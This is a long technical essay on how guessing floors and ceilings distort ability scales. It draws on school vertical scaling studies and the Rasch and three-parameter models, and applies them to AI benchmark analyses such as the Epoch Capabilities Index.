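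The study is less informative about weak models than its size suggests. Li and colleagues excluded models below the 0.1st percentile of ability because their near-zero answer patterns made the three-parameter estimates unstable. They also removed items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. An item so hard that every model guesses on it would have a correlation near zero, so this filter removes the items that would be most useful for studying guessing. The errors in the table are averages over the remaining models, most of which were probably well above the floor.

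In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but got ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The model that did better on hard items got the higher estimate. Li and colleagues stress that success on hard items is stronger evidence of high ability, but a three-parameter curve by itself implies the reverse, as Linacre's paradox shows. The gap must come from the harder items' higher discrimination, which they also noted.

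### About a hundred models in several languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested far fewer test takers. They ran 102 open models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They split the results into 53 sets by language and subject area, and fitted the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models to each.

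The guessing parameter, c, improved the fit only slightly. The measure of fit was the average negative log-likelihood per answer, which is lower when the statistical model predicts the answers better. On MMLU it fell from 0.180 with the Rasch model to 0.127 with two parameters and 0.124 with three. On MGSM the third parameter made no visible difference. In 10 of the 53 sets, three parameters fitted slightly worse than two. This should be impossible if the software finds the best values, because setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. Dhar and colleagues attribute the worse fit to the difficulty of identifying c.

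These numbers also suggest that few of the models were guessing. On a four-option item, a blind guess adds at least 0.56 to this measure on average, even if the statistical model has the right guessing rate. The average on MMLU was 0.124, so at most roughly a fifth of the answers could have been unpredictable guesses. This isn't surprising, because Dhar and colleagues had picked the highest-ranked models in their size range.

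They then tested whether the parameters help choose a shorter test. For each MMLU set, they kept the half of the items with the most information for an average model, and checked whether accuracy on that half ranked new models in the same order as accuracy on the full set. The median rank correlation was 1.00 when they chose items with the Rasch model, 0.83 with two parameters and 0.69 with three, compared with about 0.70 for random halves. On MGSM, all three methods stayed above 0.95, close to the 0.96 for random halves.

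With about 100 models, choosing items by three-parameter information was no better than choosing at random. Most of the loss came from the discrimination parameters, but adding the guessing parameter c to the formula also lowered the correlation, from 0.78 to 0.69. Picking the items with the highest estimated information also picks those whose parameters are most overestimated, and the errors are large with so few test takers. However, Dhar and colleagues ranked the models by plain accuracy on the chosen half of the items, so they did not test whether a three-parameter model gives better ability estimates.

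Two of their checks help assess whether c is meaningful. They split the models into random halves and estimated c separately for each half on MGSM. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.71, higher than for discrimination. Across languages, the correlation was about 0.35, which they take as a sign that some items have their own floor in any language.

But MGSM asks for a number, so blind guesses should almost never succeed and there is little guessing for c to measure. The agreement could instead arise because the estimates of c mostly reflect item difficulty, which is stable. Many models fail a hard item, which pulls its estimate of c towards zero, while few if any fail an easy item, so its estimate stays near the starting assumption.

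The other check compared two methods of fitting the same data. The two sets of item difficulties had a correlation of 0.93 for the Rasch model but −0.06 for the three-parameter model. Dhar and colleagues blame the low correlation on one method's prior, which overwhelmed the data when each item had more than one parameter. They used that method only for the Rasch model.

### A fixed c on whole subtasks

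*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) fixes c instead of estimating it. The paper uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and sets c for each subtask to one divided by its number of options, which ranged from 2 to 19. The marking program took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so no model lost points for an unreadable answer.

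Kearns treats a subtask's average score B as if it were the success rate on a single item, on the simplifying assumption that all its questions are equally hard. Solving the three-parameter formula for ability then gives, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

ln((B − c)/(1 − B))

This is the logit of the chance-corrected score. Kearns applied it to every score, then looked for a few underlying capabilities that could explain the results, using the methods psychologists apply to batteries of human tests.

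The transformed scores fitted better than the raw ones. One common measure of misfit, on which 0.06 or less counts as excellent, fell from 0.088 to 0.062 for the standard version of the analysis and from 0.089 to 0.068 for Kearns's own version, which also takes the size of the AI models into account. But the transformation both subtracts chance and replaces a straight line with an S-curve. Kearns did not test an S-curve with c set to zero, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the treatment of guessing.

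The noise problem described earlier is also severe for this method. On a two-option subtask with 250 questions, going from one right answer above chance to two raises the transformed score by 0.70, while one more right answer at 75% accuracy raises it by 0.03. A standard analysis of the transformed scores treats both differences as equally reliable, though the first is luck. Scores at or below chance have no transformed value.

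Even a fixed c depends on counting the options correctly. Kearns lists seven for the logical deduction subtask, but the subtask combines puzzles with three, five and seven objects, and the sample question has three options. If each kind makes up a third of the questions, a blind guesser will score 22.5% on average, rather than the 14.3% expected with seven options. Correcting for a chance rate of 14.3% would then leave the guesser with a score of almost 10% instead of zero.

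### What the floor means in a language model

Li and colleagues warn against reading c as guessing when the test taker is a language model. A non-zero floor could also come from a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, memorised items or learned shortcuts.

The clearest case is a preference for one answer letter. Suppose the weakest models in a sample all choose A 92% of the time, as Llama 3.1 8B did on the Ukrainian exam when it saw only the options. The estimated guessing parameter c will then be about 92% for items where A is correct and about 3% for the others. These estimates depend on which letter is correct, so reordering the options would change them. Human guessers prefer different letters, so their preferences partly cancel out, but language models trained on similar data may share a preference.

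Shared habits also break the assumption that, once ability is accounted for, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Li and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the leftover correlations between items averaged about zero. But a shared preference for A could also produce an average near zero, because it would create positive correlations between items keyed A and negative ones between those and the rest. Only about 1% of item pairs on ARC and HellaSwag, and 2% on TruthfulQA, had leftover correlations above 0.2, which is more reassuring. However, most of those models were probably strong enough to answer without falling back on shared habits.

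If 40% of the weak models have memorised a four-option item and the rest guess, the guessing parameter c will come out at about 55%, even though no individual model has that success rate. The models that memorised the item always get it right, and the others get it right a quarter of the time.

An item's guessing parameter, c, can distort scores when weak models have different floors on that item. Memorising an item inflates the ability estimates of the models that saw it, and the raised c then makes the models that did not see it look worse than guessers. If every weak model had the same floor, a high c would correctly keep a right answer from being taken as a sign of ability, whatever the reason weak models succeed on the item.

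Rewriting the items can expose memorisation. Shuffling the options separately for each model brings the floor closer to one over the number of options, which makes it safe to fix the guessing parameter c at that value. With only about a hundred models, or few weak ones, measuring the effective floor directly is more reliable than estimating it from a three-parameter fit.

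## What does guessing do to a scale that joins easy and hard tests?

To compare very weak models with very strong ones, we need a scale that joins easy tests to hard ones. On such a scale, guessing distorts both the test takers' scores and the distances between them.

Suppose four test takers with abilities of −4, −2, 0 and 2 logits answer four-option items of difficulty 0. Under the three-parameter formula, with c at 25%, their average scores are 26%, 34%, 62.5% and 91%. An analyst who ignores guessing and converts these scores straight to logits gets gaps of 0.36, 1.18 and 1.81, although every true gap is 2. The range shrinks from 6 logits to about 3.3, with the most shrinkage between the weakest test takers.

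Subtracting chance before the conversion restores the gaps on average, but it also amplifies the noise. The last column of the table shows where the corrected estimate will fall 95% of the time on a test with 198 items, the length of GPQA Diamond.

| True ability | Average score | Logit of the raw score | Range of the corrected estimate, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26% | −1.03 | minus infinity to −2.2 |
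| −2 | 34% | −0.67 | −3.4 to −1.3 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.51 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 91% | 2.32 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The weakest test taker's range has no lower limit, because a slightly unlucky score falls to chance or below. This test still ranks the two weakest fairly well, since the weaker one scores higher only about one time in twenty. But we can't tell from the scores whether they are one logit apart or five.

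### How link items join tests

School testers have faced this problem for a century. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully sit the same test, but schools want to know how much children learn between those ages. Testers therefore put the tests for successive grades on one scale, called a vertical scale. To build it, they include some of the same items, called link items, in the tests for neighbouring grades.

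In the tutorial *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs works through the steps with simulated pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each grade takes 20 items and shares 10 with the next. Briggs first fits the Rasch model to each grade separately. This is the simplest item response model, in which items differ only in difficulty. The software sets each grade's average ability to zero, so the shared items look easier on the grade 4 scale than on the grade 3 scale, by an average of 0.82 logits. Since the items are the same, the difference must come from the pupils, so it estimates a year's growth. The true growth is 0.8. The same comparison gives 0.57 between grades 4 and 5 and 0.40 between grades 5 and 6, close to the true values of 0.6 and 0.4.

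The analyst adds all three numbers to place grade 6 on the grade 3 scale, so an error in the first link carries over to every later grade. Fitting all the grades at once avoids this chain of links and gave nearly the same growth here, but Briggs's simulated pupils never guess.

### How lucky answers hide growth

The Rasch model estimates an item's difficulty from the number of people who get it right. Lucky answers raise that number most on hard items, where more people are guessing. Hard items therefore look easier than they are, while the estimates for easy items stay roughly correct.

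This error carries over to the estimate of growth through the link items. Suppose everyone in a younger group has an ability of 0 and everyone in an older group has an ability of 1. Without guessing, the two groups' log-odds of success would differ by one logit on any link item. The table shows the difference if everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses among four options.

| Difficulty of the link item | Younger group's score | Older group's score | Apparent growth, in logits |
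|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 80% | 91% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 80% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 45% | 62.5% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 34% | 45% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 29% | 34% | 0.25 |

Linking the tests with an easy item recovers nearly all the growth, but linking them with a very hard one misses three quarters of it. Waterbury and DeMars (2021) found the same pattern in *Anchors aweigh*, which simulated tests with varying amounts of guessing and growth and scaled them with the Rasch model. The growth estimates were unbiased when there was no guessing or no true growth. As both increased, the model underestimated growth, and the estimates were more biased with hard link items than with easy ones.

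The losses add up along a chain. If four groups are each one logit apart and every link item's difficulty equals the older group's ability, each link shows 0.70 logits of growth, so three links show 2.1 logits instead of 3.

### The Australian reading tests

Andrich, Marais and Humphry (2016, *Educational and Psychological Measurement*) looked for this effect in real data from the 2013 reading tests of NAPLAN, Australia's national testing programme. Their sample had 37,528 pupils, 9,382 from each of Years 3, 5, 7 and 9, who had all answered every item on their test. The four tests contained 134 different items, of which 128 were four-option questions and six asked for a written answer, generally a word or short phrase. The lengths of the tests imply that neighbouring years shared 38 items in total, all of them multiple-choice and so open to guessing.

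The study's method comes from Waller, who proposed in the 1970s leaving out answers to items that are much too hard for the person answering. *Estimating Parameters in the Rasch Model* describes an early version for estimating abilities without a computer. Andrich, Marais and Humphry added a way to test whether an item's difficulty changes significantly when those answers are left out, in *Using a Theorem by Andersen and the Dichotomous Rasch Model* (2012). They tried it on simulated data and on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal reasoning test, and found guessing on a substantial number of the Raven's items.

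For the reading tests, the procedure had four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to all the answers and calculate each pupil's chance of getting each item right.
2. Delete every answer, right or wrong, for which that chance is below 30%, as if the pupil had never seen the item. Then fit the model again.
3. Fit the model to the full data once more, but set the zero point so that the four easiest Year 3 items have the same average difficulty as in step 2. This makes the two sets of difficulties comparable.
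4. Fix the difficulties at their values from step 2 and use them to score each pupil on all of their answers.

The cut-off is a 30% chance of success, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, because guesses have already made weak pupils look more able and hard items look easier in the first fit. In the Rasch model, a 30% chance means the pupil's ability is about 0.85 logits below the item's difficulty. Wrong answers below the cut-off have to be removed along with right ones, because removing only the right ones would make the hard items look harder than they are.

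The fourth step is a concession, because nobody can tell which answers were guesses, and a weak pupil may have known the answer to a hard question. Andrich and his co-authors also thought pupils and policymakers were unlikely to accept a score that ignored some right answers.

The deletions stretched the scale. The standard deviation of the item difficulties rose by almost 20%, from 1.611 logits to 1.926. The easiest items stayed where they were, and the harder an item was, the further it moved. Because the stretch was uneven, multiplying the old scale by 1.2 would not have reproduced the new one.

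In Year 9, the average pupil's estimated ability was 1.071 logits higher with the corrected difficulties than in the ordinary analysis. The difference was smaller in the lower years, so the ordinary analysis had understated how much pupils progress between Year 3 and Year 9. The error grew with each year group because Year 5 joins the scale through items that Year 3 pupils found hard, Year 7 through items that Year 5 pupils found hard, and so on.

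The written-answer items in the higher years also became harder, even though nobody can guess them, because their position on the scale depends on the multiple-choice items that link the tests. A follow-up on numeracy tests, *Controlling Bias in Both Constructed Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (2018), confirmed that guessing on multiple-choice items biases the estimated difficulty of written-answer items on the same scale.

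### Why the strongest pupils lose most

On a Rasch scale, guessing can misplace strong pupils more than the pupils who guess. A pupil's place depends on the items' estimated difficulty as well as the pupil's score. If guessing makes the hardest items look one logit too easy, the analysis will place a strong pupil who gets half of them right about one logit too low. Guessing raises a weak pupil's score a little, but that pupil's place depends mainly on easy items, whose estimated difficulty is nearly right.

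This description takes the easy end of the scale as its reference point. The zero point is arbitrary, so someone who fixed it at the hard items would say that the weak pupils come out too high, but the distance between weak and strong pupils is too short either way.

Andrich and Marais (2014), in *Person Proficiency Estimates in the Dichotomous Rasch Model*, had already shown the effect with 470 simulated people whose true abilities they knew. The ordinary analysis put 11% of them above an ability of 0, while the analysis with corrected difficulties put 28% there. A bell curve with the true average and spread would have about 27% above 0. A school system that used the ordinary analysis to count its excellent pupils, taken as those above 0, would have missed more than half of them. The two analyses hardly differed at the lower end, where both put about 13% of people below −2.

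### How good is the evidence?

The Rasch model fitted the Australian data much better after the deletions. One measure of misfit, ideally 1, fell from 2.61 to 1.15. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting the answers that a model predicts worst should generally improve its fit. Good fit doesn't rule out guessing either. *A Response to Holster and Lake Regarding Guessing and the Rasch Model* (2017) filled in the items that learners had skipped with random guesses, and the Rasch model's average fit statistics stayed near 1.

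Guessing can also make an item appear to have low discrimination. In the ordinary analysis, one item that Years 3 and 5 shared seemed to separate weak pupils from strong ones less sharply than the Rasch model predicts. After the deletions, its curve fitted very well. An analyst who saw only the first result could have thrown out a sound link item.

The same danger arises when testers check their link items, usually to see whether each one is equally difficult for pupils of the same ability in both grades. DeMars and Jurich (2015), in *The interaction of ability differences and guessing when modeling DIF*, warn against trusting Rasch results for this check when the groups differ greatly in ability and people can guess. They make an exception if the analyst treats answers from people poorly matched to an item as missing, which supports Waller's approach.

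The Australian study's simulation is more convincing than its fit statistics. The researchers gave simulated pupils and items the abilities and difficulties from step 2, kept the same links between tests, and added guessing as the only departure from the Rasch model. Step 2 recovered the true average of each year group, and the four steps produced almost the same results as in the real data, so guessing alone is enough to explain the pattern.

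However, the simulation used a mild form of guessing that faded out by the time a pupil had a 30% chance of success, so the cut-off removed almost all of it. Andrich and his co-authors chose this form because their earlier study had found less guessing than the three-parameter model implies. Under the standard three-parameter model, a pupil with a 30% chance of knowing the answer still gains 17.5 percentage points from guessing, and the procedure would leave those lucky answers in. If real pupils guess that much, the true stretch is larger than the study's estimate.

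### Objections to deleting answers

Deletion can remove a lot of data. In the Raven's data, Andrich and Marais deleted 7,144 of 16,380 answers, or 44%. Seven people had no answers left, and only two people's answers to the hardest item remained, too few to estimate its difficulty reliably. However, the deleted answers were not very informative to begin with.

The procedure may also leave a small bias. A right answer slightly raises a pupil's estimated ability, which makes that answer slightly more likely to pass the cut-off. This should matter little on a test of 40 items but could matter more on a test of 10.

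Many statisticians would object to removing data to fit the model. They normally change the model to fit the data, which here would mean adding a guessing parameter. Andrich and his co-authors acknowledge this and defend the Rasch model for its other properties, such as item difficulties that don't depend on who took the test. Deletion also has the practical advantage of not requiring an estimate of each item's guessing parameter, which is hard to get. However, it throws away whatever weak pupils really knew about hard items.

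### Growth that slows for other reasons

Guessing can't explain everything odd about school scales. In the Australian data, growth still slowed from one year group to the next after the deletions. Most vertical scales show the same slowing, and some also show scale shrinkage, in which pupils' scores become less spread out in higher grades.

*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reproduces an extreme case, the 1981 scales of the American Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (CTBS), alongside results from the Northwest Evaluation Association (NWEA), an American testing organisation. The two tests use different units, so figures can be compared only within a row.

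| Test and grades | Gain between first two grades | Gain between last two grades | Standard deviation in first grade | Standard deviation in last grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBS reading, 1 to 12 | 91 | 5 | 85 | 55 |
| CTBS mathematics, 1 to 12 | 186 | 0 | 158 | 20 |
| NWEA reading, 2 to 9 | 14.7 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| NWEA mathematics, 2 to 9 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 17.4 |

NWEA's tests are adaptive, so pupils should rarely need to guess blindly, and they draw on one large pool of items, so there are no separate grade tests to link. The spread of scores on these tests hardly shrank in reading and increased in mathematics, but growth still slowed sharply. Growth can therefore slow without much guessing. Ballou lists explanations that other researchers have proposed for the shrinking spread, including tests with too few items, changes in reliability from grade to grade, floor and ceiling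 effects, and the wrong statistical model.

Shrinkage may be less common than the 1981 figures suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared 16 American states' scales for grades 3 to 8. Average yearly growth fell from the first pair of grades to the last, from 0.55 to 0.29 standard deviations in reading and from 0.53 to 0.33 in mathematics. But the spread of scores tended to fall in only nine states in reading and five in mathematics, and mostly by small amounts.

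Nine of the states used the three-parameter model and the others used the Rasch model. Growth slowed slightly less in the Rasch states, though it should have slowed more there if untreated guessing were the main cause. With each grade, yearly growth in mathematics fell by 0.042 standard deviations in the Rasch states and by 0.065 in the others, and the choice of model explained almost none of the variation. This is only a rough check, because states also differ in their curricula and link items. Two states had also reshaped their scales after finding that a higher grade scored below the one beneath it.

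A ceiling can also shrink a scale at the top. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a simulation in which test takers became steadily stronger while the test stayed the same. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the rank correlation between true and estimated ability among the top fifth fell from 0.545 to 0.276. A new kind of scale with fixed end points did no better, because test takers who answer everything correctly produce identical data.

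### The shape of the curve

The standard formulas assume that each item follows a symmetrical S-curve above the guessing floor, but real items may not. In *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014) simulated answers from lopsided curves, which raise the ordinary curve to a power and often fit real test data better. They then built vertical scales with the usual two- and three-parameter models. Growth falsely appeared to slow from grade to grade, so including a guessing parameter doesn't prevent this error. The misfit that caused it looked negligible.

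A task with two steps also has a lopsided curve, but it widens the gaps between the weakest test takers, whereas guessing shrinks them. If a test taker completes each step with probability L and has to complete both, the chance of success is L². The four test takers from the start of this example series, each two logits from the next, would then appear to be 3.8, 3.1 and 2.3 logits apart on tasks whose steps have difficulty 0.

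### Which items make the link

The choice of items that link the tests can matter as much as guessing does. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, scaled an American mathematics test for grades 3 to 7 three ways. Growth looked much larger when they linked neighbouring grades through items written for the upper grade than when they used items written for the lower grade. A mixture gave results in between.

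Upper-grade link items show more growth, although guessing should have the opposite effect, because these items are harder and guessing hides growth on hard items. A likely reason is that the older pupils have been taught the upper-grade material and the younger ones have not, so these items measure the effect of a year of lessons as well as general progress in mathematics. Student and colleagues also found that upper-grade items were less comparable across grades, so the items that show the most growth are not necessarily the best ones to use.

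The formula for joining the tests seems to matter less than other choices. Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of methodological approaches to vertical scale quality*, compared three linking methods in simulations and got very similar scales from all of them. The design of the data collection, the item response model and how its parameters were estimated made more difference. In *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, the Rasch model worked well despite moderate misfit, even when average growth was 0.7 logits, but the results depended heavily on the properties of the link items. More guessing makes item parameters harder to estimate. In the simulations of *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, raising the guessing rate by 10 percentage points lowered the correlation between true and estimated discriminations by 0.08.

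### Is a logit the same size everywhere?

Even without guessing, a scale may not measure growth in the units people have in mind. Ballou describes two pupils who can each answer two out of seven mathematics items. One has easy items on adding, subtracting and reading simple charts, and the other has hard items on fractions, algebra and solid geometry. Which pupil has to learn more mathematics to answer all seven?

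According to the Rasch model, the pupil with the easy items and the pupil with the hard items need the same increase in ability. Ballou asked staff and graduate students in a university education department which pupil had learned more. Of the 108 who replied, 47 chose the pupil with the hard items, 13 chose the pupil with the easy items, 33 said there was no way to tell, and only 15 said the amounts were equal. The survey was informal, but it shows that a logit is not what most people mean by an amount of learning. Removing the effect of guessing makes the logits consistent with the model but does not resolve this disagreement.

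### What carries over to AI models

The compression should also occur with AI models, because it doesn't depend on who is guessing. If weak models guess on hard multiple-choice tests and the analysis ignores it, those tests will look too easy and the gap between weak and strong models will look too small. A benchmark with a floor of zero can also be misplaced if its position on the scale depends on multiple-choice benchmarks.

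The problem could be worse for AI than for schools. School tests target a particular grade, so most pupils can answer a fair share of the items. Researchers often give the same hard benchmark to every model, which is like giving a Year 9 test to Year 3. But a model can take any test as long as someone can still run the model. Weak and strong models can therefore take many of the same items, without a chain of linked tests in which errors build up.

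Deleting a language model's answers to items that are too hard for it raises no question of fairness. But the cut-off has to be above the model's effective floor, which can be higher than 30%, as it was for Ministral 8B on the Ukrainian judges' exam. The method also needs many test takers because it discards data. The Australian study had more than 9,000 pupils in each year group, but a comparison of AI models may include about a hundred models, and the hardest items could lose nearly all their answers.

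The usual alternative, a three-parameter model, can also be inaccurate when test takers guess at different rates. In one such condition of Sideridis and Alghamdi's simulations, with 500 people and six items, the model underestimated item difficulty by 1.38 on average. The simulated people guessed unusually well, so the error may be smaller in practice. But AI models also have very different floors, and underestimating item difficulty compresses a scale.

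Training can make link items misleading for AI models, much as teaching can for students. If developers train newer models on material that resembles a well-known benchmark, its items will be easier for those models than their general ability would suggest. Using that benchmark as a link would then exaggerate progress, while guessing by the older models would hide some of it. The two errors might partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the scores alone.

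Of the lessons from school testing, the apparent slowing of progress transfers least well to AI models. When every model takes the same four-option test, uncorrected guessing makes steady progress seem to speed up, with successive gaps of 2 logits appearing as 0.36, 1.18 and 1.81. On tasks that require two successful steps, the same progress seems to slow down, with the gaps appearing as 3.8, 3.1 and 2.3. Anyone who uses a single scale to claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down therefore needs to check the assumed curve first, especially near the floor.

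## How do floors and ceilings distort today's AI capability indexes?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which gives each AI model one number, grew out of the work in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both apply the S-curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. From these scores they estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate.

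They used least squares, which picks the estimates that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They added a penalty on large estimates to keep them finite. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these were too poorly connected to the rest. A looser rule gave similar results with more outliers.

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 has the record score, 174.

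Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table gives their expected scores at four index values, with the two lowest rows calculated from the same formula.

| Index value | ARC-AGI, abstract puzzles (slope 0.21) | WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 125 | 1.4% | 16% |
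| 115 | 0.2% | 8% |

ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML does near an index score of 145. At lower scores, a gap of ten index points corresponds to about one percentage point on ARC-AGI and eight on WeirdML, so WeirdML distinguishes between weak models far better, although the two benchmarks are equally hard on average.

### Does the index subtract chance?

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index applies the usual chance correction to scores on tests that allow guessing before the fit, so that random guessing counts as zero.

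Ho and colleagues mention in a footnote that scores on four-option tests typically start at 25%, but their formula runs from 0% to 100%, and they don't specify whether they corrected the scores for guessing before applying it. This affects even the zero point of their scale. A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on WinoGrande, whose items have two options. That score is what blind guessing would get if the scores are raw, but it means the model got 75% of the items right if they are corrected.

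Correcting for chance also produces negative scores, which the current index can't use. Epoch AI raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9%. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 13% for open-mistral-7b, all because of badly formatted answers. The correction would change these scores to −13% and −16%, and the 0.1% minimum would then raise them all to 0.1%, the same score as a model that guessed at random in the right format.

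Epoch AI also raises scores near the floor by using a model's highest result when it has several on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking. This makes sense for finding out what a strong model can do, but if a blind guesser took GPQA Diamond five times independently, its best score would average almost 29%, or nearly 5% after correction for guessing. Averaging many runs at each setting before taking the maximum would remove most of this bias, provided that the model guesses anew each time.

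### Which models get a number

The simplest defence against floor scores is to leave out models with few other scores. Epoch AI includes a model in the general index only if at least four of its scores, after correction, are between 10% and 90%. The index then uses all of that model's scores, including those near zero.

Epoch AI also publishes indexes for single domains, such as mathematics and software engineering. To avoid very noisy results, it requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Within that range, a lucky answer distorts the estimate less, since even a rise from 5% to 6% adds only about 0.2 logits.

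On a four-option test, a score of 5% after correction for guessing is a raw score of 28.75%, which a blind guesser would reach about one time in eight on a single run of GPQA Diamond. The general index's 10% limit corresponds to a raw score of 32.5%, which a guesser would reach less than 1% of the time on a test of that length. Requiring four such scores makes it very unlikely that a guesser would qualify by chance. On domain tests where the model has to produce the answer, guessing is hardly a concern, and the 5% limit mainly excludes scores based on a few successes.

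These rules can't place an excluded model on the scale. They also require a weak model to have results on tests easy enough for it, many of which are old. Epoch AI lists 14 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, for which it relies on developer-reported scores. The 14 include MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk that developers choose which results to publish, and offsets it with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Those are mostly newer and harder, so they help less with weak models.

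An early data set from the index shows how much a model's index value can depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI lists a GSM8K score of 35% for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and 34% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their index values are 84.5 and 105.4, so the 21-point gap must come from their scores on other benchmarks. The gap may be fair, since a small model trained for code could be good at arithmetic and know little else. But if some of the other scores were close to chance, part of the gap is poorly measured.

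### How much a very low score counts

In the same data, seven models have FrontierMath scores that round to 0%. Their index values range from 127.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 134.3 for Mistral Medium 3. FrontierMath contributes almost nothing to the gap between these two models. On OTIS Mock AIME, an easier set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 4% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32%.

Such zeros have little effect on a least-squares fit. The typical error of the paper's fit is about 10 percentage points. If a model scores 0%, predictions of 1% and 0.1% are both well within that error, although they are 2.3 logits apart. This is a reasonable way to treat noisy data, but it means that the position of a model with mostly floor scores depends mostly on its few other results and on the penalty on large values.

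In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which calculates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons. Each score now comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves confined between 0 and 1, with

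standard deviation = 2s × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points for an expected score of 50% and only 2 points for an expected score of 1%. Small differences near the floor therefore count for much more than they did under least squares.

The value that replaces an exact 0% or 100% also affects the index. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out the problem at the upper end within two weeks of the change. Suppose s in the formula is 0.1 and a model has one perfect score. If the analyst enters that score as 99.9%, the best-fitting expected score is 98.8%. If the analyst enters 99%, it is 97.4%. These two expected scores are 0.8 logits apart, or about 4 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 10 on one as gentle as WeirdML.

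Those figures are for one score alone, and a model's other results will reduce the effect. The curve is symmetrical, so the same arithmetic applies to zeros. A guessing model that lands just below chance gets 0.1%, and one that lands slightly above it might get 1%. On that benchmark alone, they would also be 0.8 logits apart.

### Which oddities in the paper are floor effects?

The clearest distortion is that indexes probably overestimate how hard the newest benchmarks are, since nearly all scores on them are close to zero. To measure uncertainty, Ho and colleagues shifted each estimate until the fit became 5% worse, and the estimates for the hardest benchmarks could move furthest. Flawed questions can add to the overestimate, because a wrong official answer lowers every model's score.

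The estimated rate of progress is harder to interpret. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding about 100 older scores lowered the rate from 0.55 units a year to 0.42 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46). When Ho and colleagues repeated the main fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So adding the older scores changed the rate more than most random changes to the set of benchmarks did.

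Guessing by the early models could produce a drop like this if the fit didn't correct for chance, but progress may also have been slower in those years. In the main data, the best-fitting pair of lines changes slope in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, so a trend that starts earlier will include more of the slow period. The usual explanation for the faster rate is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier rose 14 index points a year from September 2024, when those models arrived, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

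Also, only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022 had enough scores, and Ho and colleagues regard their positions as unreliable. Epoch AI still leaves out models from before 2023 for this reason. A useful check would be to repeat the long fit with and without chance correction. If the correction moved the rate most of the way from 0.42 back to 0.55, guessing would be the main cause of the difference.

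They also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, but kept only scores between 5% and 95%. The real data include the flat ends of the curves, so these simulations don't show how the method handles floors. Even without floors, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

The long fit also places the version of GPT-3 in the data at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is therefore about 0.6 and the next one about 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that change feel gradual, and that the sparse early data may have put GPT-3 in the wrong place.

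A guessing floor would shrink the measured step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but probably not by enough to explain its size. Correcting for chance increases the distance between the original GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU and a score of 85% by a quarter, from 1.98 logits to 2.47. If the correction had the same effect on every benchmark, the step would grow from 0.6 to about 0.75. The correction would be larger on harder multiple-choice tests, where GPT-3 scored closer to chance.

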